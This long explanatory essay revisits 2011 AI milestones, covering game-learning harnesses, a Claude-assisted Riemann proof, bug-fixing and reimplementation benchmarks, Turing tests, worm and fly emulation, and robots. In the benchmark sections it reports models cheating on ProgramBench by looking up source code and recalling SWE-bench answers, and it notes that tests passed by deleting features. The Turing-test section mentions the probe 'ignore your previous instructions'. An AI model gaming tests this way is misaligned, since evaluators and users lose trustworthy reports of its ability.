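| Official setup, with each screen as a grid of numbers | 13.33% |
| Screens as pictures | 47.32% |
| More actions and time | 51.66% |
| One continuous conversation, condensed when it gets too long | 65.82% |
| Two files of notes | 70.05% |
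| Every past screen available for inspection | 94.10% |
| Exact colour values for chosen pixels | 99.00% |

In the official setup, switching from number grids to pictures more than tripled the score. The format mattered much less once the model had a good memory. When Han and colleagues put the number grids back into the complete system, it did about as well as with pictures.

Scores on public games are weaker evidence than the official results because designers can fit a harness to games they have seen. The ARC Prize Foundation demonstrated this with a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. In another of its tests, Opus 4.6 used a harness that researchers had developed using three of the games, and scored 97.1% on a version of another game and 0% on a different one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* therefore treats harness scores on ARC-AGI-3 as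 self-reported.

Schema and VISTA also did well on other games, which makes it less likely that their designers had simply fitted them to these ones. With Schema, GPT-6 Astra solved all 21 public DiG-bench games, compared with 19 without it at the same reasoning setting. The gain was larger at medium effort, from 11 to 19. VISTA with GPT-5.6 Sol beat the novice human score on a set of 34 browser games. Together with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on private games, these results make it likely that current systems can learn many small, unfamiliar games in about as few actions as people need.

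### After the session

AlphaZero and MuZero store what they learn in their networks' weights, so they keep it permanently. A language model that learns one of these new games does not change its weights. Its knowledge of the game is in the text of the session and in any files the harness keeps. VISTA's notes, for example, carry what the model has learned from one level to the next, and into a new conversation when the old one becomes too long. If the harness deletes the notes and the record of play, the model will have to discover the rules again.

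A harness can avoid this by keeping the notes or turning them into a skill file. To make the skill part of the model itself, developers have to train the model further on records of play. Some entries in the earlier ARC competitions adjusted their weights during the test, including the 2025 winner, from NVIDIA's NVARC team. But this produced a solver for one puzzle at a time, not a system that steadily improved at everything it had practised.

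## Original work, bug fixing and reverse engineering

The designers of all these games knew the solutions in advance. Magfrump's first item, original and valuable work, has no known solution to compare against, so it is hard to judge in most fields, though in mathematics a computer can check every step of a proof. Bug fixing and reverse engineering are harder to judge than the games but easier than most original work, because testers can run a program and compare what it does with what it should do.

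### Original work before 2011

Magfrump's examples were automated proof systems and computer-generated music. The best-known success of an automated prover at the time was proving the Robbins conjecture, a 1930s question about which equations are enough to define the algebra of logic. EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, proved it in 1996 after about eight days of deriving new equations from old ones. The proof was original mathematics, but the method suited few problems, because the number of possible equations grows very fast and most mathematics does not reduce to a few short equations.

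Another commenter on lukeprog's post, djcb, wanted to see smaller steps toward AGI and suggested software that discovers and proves interesting theorems. Djcb wrote that existing programs could do relatively simple proofs, but none could prove a result like Fermat's Last Theorem.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

AI has now passed that standard. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function:

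ζ(*s*) = 1/1^*s* + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …

The sum works only when the real part of *s* is above 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to *x*, called li(*x*), is never far from the true number π(*x*):

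|π(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* × ln *x* / (8π) for *x* ≥ 2,657

For *x* = 1,000,000 the error must be below about 550. The estimate is about 78,628 and the true number is 78,498, so the error is 130.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how they divided the work. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier area. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced the technique with a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives the length as the square root of *X*, a quantity in the argument, and identifies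 the transformations as theta lifts.

Alpöge chose the approach but credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits to limited mastery of some of the mathematics. Claude therefore supplied parts of the argument that Alpöge could not yet fully explain.

### What a computer-checked proof settles

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. A Lean theorem consists of a statement and a proof. In simplified notation, the statement here is:

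```
for every complex number s:
  if zeta(s) = 0 and s is not -2, -4, -6, ...
  then the real part of s is 1/2
```

Reviewers have to check that this short statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, and rule out hidden assumptions, unfinished steps and faults in the checking software. They do not have to read the 17 million lines, because Lean verifies that each step follows from earlier ones.

According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several separate programs verified the proof itself, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The programs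 worked from an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not have affected them. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result on 21 November.

Their certificate covers the original Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge's release also proves the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family that includes the zeta function.

Computers had helped to check new mathematics before, but in the case that Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* describes, a person had found the proof. Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked the Lean community in 2020 to check it because nobody else knew the area well enough. The check took half a year, and translating even a one-page textbook proof could take people days or weeks.

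The checks establish that the theorem is true but don't explain why. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge its $1 million prize for the problem.

The result is unusually strong evidence for magfrump's first item. No proof existed before, so Claude could not have copied one from its training data. The proof is also valuable because mathematicians had already proved many other theorems that assume the generalized hypothesis.

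OpenAI, like Anthropic, has used its models to work on famous problems. Hindustan Times reports that in September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the problem concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In this version, an outside force acts on the fluid.

### Music and poetry

Originality is much harder to score in the arts. When magfrump mentioned computer-generated music, a commenter named Normal_Anomaly linked to some and said they enjoyed it. Normal_Anomaly added that an earlier version of the program had aimed only to imitate other composers.

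The composer David Cope had been writing such programs since the 1980s. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard three pieces in the style of Bach: one by Bach, one by Cope's program EMI and one by Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. The audience thought EMI's piece was by Bach and Larson's was by the computer. EMI imitated Bach well, but it worked by recombining patterns from his own music, so the result is poor evidence of originality.

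In a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, people who mostly knew little about poetry tried to distinguish poems by famous poets from imitations by the language model GPT-3.5. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly less often than if they had guessed. They also rated the imitations higher on average. Experts might have judged differently, and the study tested imitation rather than originality.

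A test of originality would have to reward both novelty and quality. Random notes are new but worthless, while a close copy of a good song may please listeners without being new. No program can determine whether a piece has both, and human judges often disagree.

Magfrump asked only for original, valuable work and named proof systems as an example, so AI has clearly reached the first milestone. A stricter version that also required the AI to choose the problem and the approach would need evidence other than the Riemann proof.

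### How a program repairs a bug

Suppose a program includes this function, written in the language Python:

```
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

It crashes on an empty list because it divides by zero, and a user reports that it should return 0. A programming agent typically works in a loop:

1. Reproduce the fault. The agent writes a test that calls the function with an empty list and expects 0. The test crashes, which confirms the report.
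2. Locate the cause. The error message points to the division. In a large program the cause may be far from the crash, so the agent searches the code and reads the relevant files.
3. Edit the code. The agent adds a line that returns 0 when the list is empty.
4. Run the new test and the old ones. If any test fails, the agent returns to step 2.

Programs did a version of this before 2011. GenProg, which Westley Weimer and colleagues introduced in 2009, started from a program that failed at least one test. It made many variants by deleting, copying or swapping statements, mainly in the parts of the program that the failing test ran. It scored each variant by the tests it passed, combined the best ones and repeated this until a variant passed every test. GenProg worked without understanding the code, but it could only reuse statements already in the program.

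In 2012 GenProg's developers reported repairing 55 of 105 bugs in large programs for about $8 each. Zichao Qi and colleagues re-examined the repairs in 2015 and found correct ones for only two of the bugs. Most of the other repairs amounted to deleting a feature.

The function above shows how this can happen. Suppose the only old test checks that the average of 2 and 4 is 3. This "repair" passes both tests:

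```
def average(numbers):
    if len(numbers) != 2:
        return 0
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

It also returns 0 for the average of 1, 2 and 3. A correct repair has to work for every input, not just the ones somebody thought to test.

### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench, from 2023, became the standard test of bug fixing by language models. Each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the report. Hidden tests check that the change works and that it hasn't broken anything else. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

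In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company explains why it stopped using the benchmark that February. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, of two main kinds:

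- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow. One required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution with another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too broad. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two others.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones o3 had trouble with. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%. A model that failed all 82 and solved the rest would score 83.6%, only slightly above the best score at the time.

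Models could also get past faulty tests by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required adding a setting called `edit_only` that the description left out, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the real project had introduced it around version 4.1. Gemini 3 Flash could recite the details of one problem and its solution when given only the identification number. Gains above about 80% could therefore mean that a model had seen more of the answers.

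Tests on private code avoid much of this problem because the code is less likely to be in a model's training data. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes 65 tasks based on changes that the data company's engineers had made to its own software, with the original tests hidden from the agents. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, solved 62 of the tasks at least once in three attempts. However, the company was partly testing its own product.

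### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Code can pass every test and still burden the people who maintain a project. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined agents' work on a small sample of 18 real tasks. The code often worked but was not usable as it stood, because of missing tests, bad formatting or poor quality.

FrontierCode, from the software company Cognition, measures whether a maintainer would accept a change. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of well-known open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task and decided which requirements a change must meet. A solution that misses any of these requirements scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on a weighted list of criteria that also includes things such as style and readability.

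Some criteria use ordinary tests, and others use a language model as a judge. One criterion runs the agent's new tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there would not have caught the bug.

In one task, the agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly, which violated a blocking criterion. The output was the same, but if somebody later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go to the new place.

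Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published that October, introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria, more of which cover thoroughness. For example, if the same bug occurs in two places and the bug report mentions only one, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Kimi K3, which had scored 44.2% on the previous version, fell to 17.7%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

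The 49.1% is an average score, not the share of changes that maintainers would accept. A solution scores zero unless it meets all the blocking criteria, and at most 100% if it does, so at least 49.1% of the solutions must have met them. The criteria may also be stricter than normal practice, because in 80% of the tasks the model solution differs from the change that the project accepted.

The "automated bug fixing programs" that magfrump listed as a milestone arguably already existed in 2011, although the repairs made by one of them, GenProg, were mostly bad. Agents now fix many real bugs in large programs, which meets the milestone on any reasonable reading, but they are not yet reliable enough for maintainers to accept their work without review.

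### How WINE imitates Windows

Magfrump's item on reverse engineering gives WINE as its example. A Windows program opens files and draws windows by calling functions that Windows provides under fixed names. These functions form an interface, and WINE supplies its own versions of them that run on Linux and other systems.

When a program calls the Windows function CreateFileW to open "Report.txt", WINE passes the request to the corresponding Linux function. It also has to reproduce Windows' behavior. Windows normally ignores capitalization in file names and Linux does not, so WINE has to look for "report.txt" too. If no matching file exists, WINE must return the same error number as Windows, because the program may depend on it.

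WINE's developers use Microsoft's documentation, but it leaves out many details, so they write small test programs, run them on real Windows and make WINE behave the same way. This is reverse engineering from observed behaviour, without access to the original source code.

### Learning a machine from questions

Magfrump especially wanted theoretical results about reverse engineering. An important one already existed. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that can learn any machine with a finite number of internal states by asking two kinds of question:

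- Membership query: what does the machine do after this sequence of inputs?
- Equivalence query: is my model of the machine correct? If not, the answer includes a sequence on which the model is wrong.

Consider a lamp with one button. It starts on, and it is on again after every third press. L* does not know this.

1. It asks about zero, one and two presses, and learns that the lamp is on, off and off.
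2. The simplest model has two states: on at the start, and off forever after the first press. L* asks whether this is correct.
3. The answer is no, because the lamp is on after three presses.
4. One press and two presses looked the same, but one more press leaves the lamp off in the first case and turns it on in the second. L* therefore adds a column to its table for what happens after another press.

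| Presses so far | Lamp now | Lamp after one more press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | On | Off |
| 1 | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On |
| 3 | On | Off |
| 4 | Off | Off |

The table has three different rows, so the new model has three states. Three presses give the same row as none, so the third press returns the lamp to its first state. L* submits the new model for checking, and this time the model is correct.

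Angluin proved that L* always finds the smallest correct model. Learning a machine with *n* states takes at most *n* equivalence queries, and the number of membership queries grows only polynomially with *n*, with the number of possible inputs and with the length of the longest counterexample.

The equivalence query is hard to answer in practice, because nobody outside Microsoft can say whether a copy of Windows is complete. Testing cannot fully replace it. Suppose the lamp also had ten number keys and a secret ten-digit code that turned it blue. Finding the code could take 10 billion attempts, and until then a model without it would look perfect. Random tests give a weaker guarantee. A model that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), but a model that passes may still be wrong on rare inputs.

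### Rebuilding whole programs

Language models can attempt to reimplement existing software, as WINE's developers do. *SpecFirst* (2026) describes the usual method as a loop in which an agent reads the documentation, runs the original program on chosen inputs, and then writes, tests and refines its own version. Hidden tests take the place of Angluin's equivalence query.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 such tasks. The originals range from small tools to the video software FFmpeg, with a median of 8,635 lines of code. The agent can run the original but cannot read its code or use the internet. In a separate trial with internet access, judges concluded that three of the four models tested had cheated on 20–36% of the tasks, mostly by looking up the source code.

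In May 2026, none of nine models completely reproduced any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. About a week later, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed GPT-5.5 as having solved one program (0.5%) and nearly solved 13.5%.

Results on MirrorCode are more favourable. Models must copy 25 programs, and each copy must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. No model solved any of the largest programs.

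Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes an attempt by Opus 4.7 to rebuild gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. The attempt took 14 hours and cost $251. The researchers estimate that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best copies passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, but the benchmark requires passing all of them, so gotree remains unsolved.

Opus 4.7 scored 0% on ProgramBench and 56% on MirrorCode, so something other than the model must explain the gap. One likely cause is that it put less effort into ProgramBench, where it spent an average of $3.81 per task with a six-hour limit, while a single MirrorCode attempt could cost hundreds of dollars or more. The programs also differed, and Epoch AI gave the agents example tests and a tool to run them, whereas ProgramBench kept all its tests hidden.

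Both benchmarks use open-source programs, so the models may have memorized some of the original code. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on some they had memorized, though memorization may still have helped. Much stronger models have come out since these tests.

### Recovering source code

Decompilation reconstructs source code from a compiled program file. A compiler turns source code into processor instructions and usually discards variable names and much of the structure. Different source code can produce the same instructions, so nobody can be sure of recovering the original text. The practical goal is readable code that behaves the same way.

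Traditional decompilers follow fixed rules and produce code that is hard to read and often does not compile. Language models can tidy up this output or work directly from the processor instructions. *SK2Decompile* (2025) uses one model to recover the structure and another to choose names. It reports that about 70% of the recovered functions ran correctly on one standard set of short programs and 60% on another.

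Kohli and colleagues (2026) reported lower figures in a larger comparison, *SoK: Are LLMs Reliable at Source Code Recovery?*. They compiled 500 functions for nine types of processor, with five compiler settings each, and with and without the original names, which produced 45,000 samples. The table shows four of the eight methods they tested.

| Method | Compiles and fits the rest of the program | Runs correctly | Compiles to identical bytes |
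|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | 64% | 58% | 22% |
| FidelityGPT | 47% | 35% | 17% |
| SK2Decompile | 53% | 33% | 19% |
| Nova | 9% | 3% | 3% |

"Runs correctly" means that the function gave the right results on the available tests. The last column reports a stricter check, whether the recovered code compiles to the same bytes as the original. If it does, the two behave identically on every input, which passing the tests doesn't guarantee. But a correct function can fail this check, because there are many ways to write the same calculation.

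Agent4Decompile did best partly because it uses compiler and test errors to repair its code. Kohli and colleagues ran it on Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized open model, so 58% is probably well below what the strongest models could achieve. But the samples were single C functions, and results for other languages were much worse.

Magfrump's wording does not require an AI to do the reverse engineering, so WINE and L* had already met the milestone in 2011. If an AI has to do it, the milestone is partly reached. By mid-2026 agents could rebuild some medium-sized programs from their behaviour but failed on the largest ones, and WINE has millions of lines of code. The benchmarks also add nothing to the theory of reverse engineering.

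## Passing as human, simulating a worm and handling the physical world

Two of magfrump's remaining milestones are chatbots that win Turing tests and a computation that behaves exactly like a worm. Both must match the behavior of a living thing, much as WINE must run a program just as Windows would. The last milestone is robots that can cross rough ground and handle objects with fine control.

### Turing's game and the Loebner Prize

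Alan Turing introduced the imitation game in 1950. In its first version, a man and a woman answer an interrogator's written questions from another room, and the interrogator tries to decide which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Most researchers now use a simpler version, in which the interrogator tries to tell a person from a machine.

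Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. People often give the Turing test's pass mark as fooling 30% of interrogators for five minutes, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure comes from the prediction, which was separate from the test. The prediction sets an easier standard than being indistinguishable from a person, because an interrogator who only guessed would be right half the time.

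Magfrump was probably thinking of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest that began in 1991. The judges awarded a prize to the most humanlike program, even if it fooled nobody. In 2008 the winner, Elbot, convinced three of the 12 judges that it was human. Such programs relied on scripted replies and changes of subject. At a separate event in 2014, a program called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of the judges by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, whose age and imperfect English excused the program's mistakes.

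### Five minutes with a person and a machine

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a much more careful experiment. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, describe how they recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. A round had three steps:

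1. The interrogator opened two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a machine.
2. They exchanged messages for up to five minutes. The software delayed the machine's replies so that their speed would not give it away.
3. The interrogator decided which witness was human and gave a reason.

The machines included two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. A minimal prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and supplied recent news and details of the game. A persona prompt also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen added GPT-4o with the minimal prompt and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. They used ELIZA to check the interrogators, because if they could not recognise even ELIZA, a 50% score for a better model might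 only mean the interrogators were not paying attention.

The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human, over 1,023 games.

| Machine | Students | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% |

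Across both groups, participants took GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people it competed against. The figures were 56% for LLaMa with the persona and 23% for ELIZA. With the minimal prompt, the students recognised both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa as machines much more often than chance, so the models passed only with the persona. The students were harder to fool than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life.

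The five-minute conversations were short, typically only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and a fixed time of 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. LLaMa, the only language model in both experiments, had scored 65% with Prolific participants in the shorter games. The nine-point drop is small enough to be chance.

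Speech was harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly identified 84% of spoken dialogues between a person and a machine. They also mistook about 30% of dialogues between two people for ones with a machine.

### What passing shows

Turing argued that if people cannot tell a machine from a person, they have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. Critics usually object that people too readily see a mind in a simple program. Interrogators chose ELIZA as the human 23% of the time, which seems to support this objection, but some chose it because it was rude or sarcastic, which did not fit their idea of an AI.

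A more serious problem is that the interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they gave a witness's ignorance as the reason for judging it human, they were usually right, so a model that knows far more than most people must hide some of its knowledge to pass. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a witness seems, or more exactly how well it matches the interrogator's idea of a person. This explains how GPT-4.5, which was told to act like an introvert who uses slang, could beat real people who were given no such persona.

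Jones and Bergen reject the view that the models passed through simple tricks alone, because each model had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. But GPT-4.5's score of 73% is not quite indistinguishability. An interrogator who reversed every verdict on it would have been right 73% of the time, so the conversations contained a usable difference, which people might learn to spot with practice and feedback. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, and experts might do this routinely.

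Magfrump asked only for chatbots that win Turing tests, and language models had done that by 2025. It is still an open question whether one could pass as human through several hours of questioning by an expert.

### Why emulation starts with a worm

*C. elegans* has 302 neurons by the usual count, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain, and its nervous system varies little from worm to worm. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of its wiring, or connectome, the first for any animal. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the 15-year project behind the map. The researchers photographed thin slices of several worms with an electron microscope and traced the neurons on prints with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which pass electrical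 signals directly.

A wiring diagram is still not enough to simulate the worm. In a simple model, the activity *V* of neuron *i* changes according to

τ*ᵢ* × d*Vᵢ*/d*t* = −*Vᵢ* + Σ over *j* of *wᵢⱼ* *f*(*Vⱼ*) + *Iᵢ*

Here τ*ᵢ* sets how slowly neuron *i* responds, *f* describes how much signal a neuron sends at a given level of activity, and *Iᵢ* is input from the senses. The weight *wᵢⱼ* is the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, and is positive if the connection is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. The connectome shows which weights are not zero, and the number of synapses roughly indicates their size, but the connectome does not give their signs or the values of τ and *f*.

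Two neurons that connect to each other can behave differently under the same wiring diagram, depending on the weights of their connections. If both weights are positive and large, activity in one neuron can keep both switched on. If both are negative, the neuron that starts first can silence the other. If one is positive and the other negative, the neurons' activity can rise and fall in turn.

The equation also leaves out a lot of biology. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, signalling chemicals that can act on neurons not directly connected to the one that released them. Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated single neurons and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs, and the signals often differed from what the wiring predicted. The simulation also needs a body, because every movement changes what the worm senses next.

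### What the simulated worms can do

The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, a volunteer project. Asterisk traces it to a new year's resolution to simulate the whole *C. elegans* brain, which the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted on 1 January 2010. OpenWorm combines a model of the nervous system with a physical model of the body and can reproduce basic crawling. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals travel from the neurons to the body but not back, so the simulated worm cannot respond to what it touches. The project's roadmap (OpenWorm, 2026) runs from the current 302-neuron simulation to a complete animal of 959 cells, most of which is still to be built.

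BAAIWorm, from 2024, simulates a worm's brain, body and surroundings in a closed loop. Mengdi Zhao and colleagues modelled 136 neurons in detail and connected them to a body with 96 muscles. They adjusted the synapses until the relationships between the neurons' activity resembled those in recordings from real worms. The simulated worm then zigzagged toward food, as real ones do. But it has fewer than half of a real worm's neurons and only one kind of behaviour, whereas real worms also avoid danger, learn which smells go with food, and sleep.

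Other researchers have tried to predict the worm's brain activity directly. In 2024 Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks made useful predictions for about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate from the same work that predicting 180 time steps, about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Nobody has yet published a large set of recordings that covers at least 90% of the worm's neurons at once. In The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Ed Boyden and Konrad Körding argue for running several kinds of experiment on each of many animals.

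### Flies have overtaken worms

The fruit fly has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm, but its connectome is newer and researchers know what many of its cell types do. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a video of a simulated fly that walked to food, stopped to clean its antennae and ate. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, reports that Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The foundation disputed that Eon had done so.

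Eon Systems' more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explains that a published model of about 140,000 brain neurons sent signals to the virtual body through a few selected neurons. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly the brain's signals affected the body. The fly also had a model of the visual system, but that model had little effect on behaviour.

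Brunton, Abe and colleagues showed why a realistic video proves little in *The digital sphinx* (2026). They connected the worm's 302-neuron connectome to a simulated fly body. They sent signals from the body to the worm's sensory neurons at random, and used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked like a real one, although worms have no legs. The trained network had done all the learning, and Brunton and colleagues think random wiring would have worked as well as the worm's.

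*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, October 2026) included the control needed to address this criticism. The team simulated 172,433 neurons from a fly's brain and nerve cord without training the network. One fixed rule converted smells and approaching objects into sensory neuron activity, and another converted leg motor neuron activity into steps. Twenty simulated flies searched for 32 odour sources in nine walled arenas.

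| Version | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Each neuron keeps its number and type of connections but gets new partners | 18% |
| Same leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

This is good evidence that the real wiring matters for finding odours, because both rules were the same in the first two versions. The simulation still differs from a real fly in many ways. When Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways with known functions, such as the one from the taste of sugar to feeding, only seven behaved as required. A signal for escape did not reach the jumping muscles until they added an electrical connection that was missing from the data. An odour activated 68% of the cells in one memory area, compared with 5–10% in a real fly, until they weakened one class of synapse. The rule for stepping also prevented the simulated fly from walking backwards.

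No simulation of the worm or the fly comes close to meeting magfrump's "exactly like" standard. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the field has no standard tests for judging an emulation. The main obstacle is a shortage of biological measurements, so slow progress here reflects the state of neuroscience more than that of AI. But AI has helped with the mapping and, together with faster microscopes, has cut the cost of reconstructing a neuron from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

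### Walking on rough ground

Magfrump considered the robotics item "existent" in 2011, with some justification. Boston Dynamics' four-legged BigDog could already walk on snow and steep slopes. In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded 50 out of 50 towels, taking about 25 minutes for each. Engineers had written most of the rules these robots followed, while their successors learn much more of what they do.

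Walking robots usually learn in simulation, by reinforcement learning. A simulated robot can fall millions of times without breaking, and thousands of copies can practise at once. The difficulty is that no simulation matches reality exactly. Developers therefore vary the physics at random, including the friction of the ground, the robot's weight, the strength of its motors and the shape of the terrain. Training looks for the controller π with the best average reward:

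maximize over π: average over ξ of *R*(π, ξ)

Here ξ is one random set of physical conditions and *R* is the reward for walking well in them. Suppose controller A scores 10 on dry ground and 0 on ice, while controller B scores 7 on both. Training only on dry ground selects A. If half the simulated ground is icy, A averages 5 and B averages 7, so training selects B. A controller that walks well in many simulated conditions is more likely to walk well in the real world.

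In a 2022 paper, Takahiro Miki and colleagues at ETH Zurich used this approach for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They first trained a "teacher" controller that had perfect information about the simulated ground. They then trained a "student" to do the same from noisy sensor readings like those of the real robot. The student also learned when to rely less on its cameras, such as when tall grass looks like a solid step but the legs pass through it. The robot completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike with 120 metres of climbing in 78 minutes without falling. One hike is too few to give a reliable failure rate, but the route was much more varied than a staged demonstration.

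### Using hands

Fine manipulation is harder to learn this way, because it is difficult to simulate how cloth folds or how a lid catches on a thread. Developers rely more on demonstrations. A person operates the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements. A neural network then learns to predict the person's movement *a* from the images and the instruction, for instance by minimizing

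average of ‖π(images, instruction) − *a*‖²

Many recent systems are vision-language-action models. They start from a model already trained on large numbers of images and texts, and further training teaches it to produce motor commands. Because of the earlier training, the model may recognise a toy chicken that was in none of the demonstrations.

Such systems now do simple jobs very reliably in familiar conditions, but results vary a lot when the conditions change. The three studies below all tested π0.5, a widely used model from the company Physical Intelligence, and in each one the study's own new system did best.

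| Study and test | New system | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *CofactVLA* (2026), nine skills such as putting an apple on a plate | 96.7% | 93.0% |
| *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), unfamiliar objects, clutter and lighting | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| *World Pilot* (2026), closing a container with a changed lid or position | 65–70% | 30% or less |

The tasks differ, so unfamiliar conditions may not explain the whole fall in π0.5's scores. *World Pilot* is a fairer comparison because it gave every system 100 demonstrations per task and tested the same four tasks in familiar and changed settings. Its own system lost up to 20 percentage points when the setting changed, while the others lost 25 to 50. But the samples are small. The lower figure for closing the container is 13 successes in 20 trials, which is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%.

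Longer jobs give robots more chances to fail. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a system called VLAct scored 92.5% on short, familiar tasks. On a long task in which every object was replaced with an unfamiliar kind and other conditions changed, it scored 82.5%, compared with 47.5% for a similar model without VLAct's additional training. The long-task score gives partial credit for each completed step, so VLAct probably finished the whole task in fewer than 82.5% of attempts.

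Moving to a different robot is even harder. With a few demonstrations on a new two-armed robot, Qwen-RobotManip's success rates on five tasks ranged from 10% to about 57%. It removed a screw cap in four of ten attempts.

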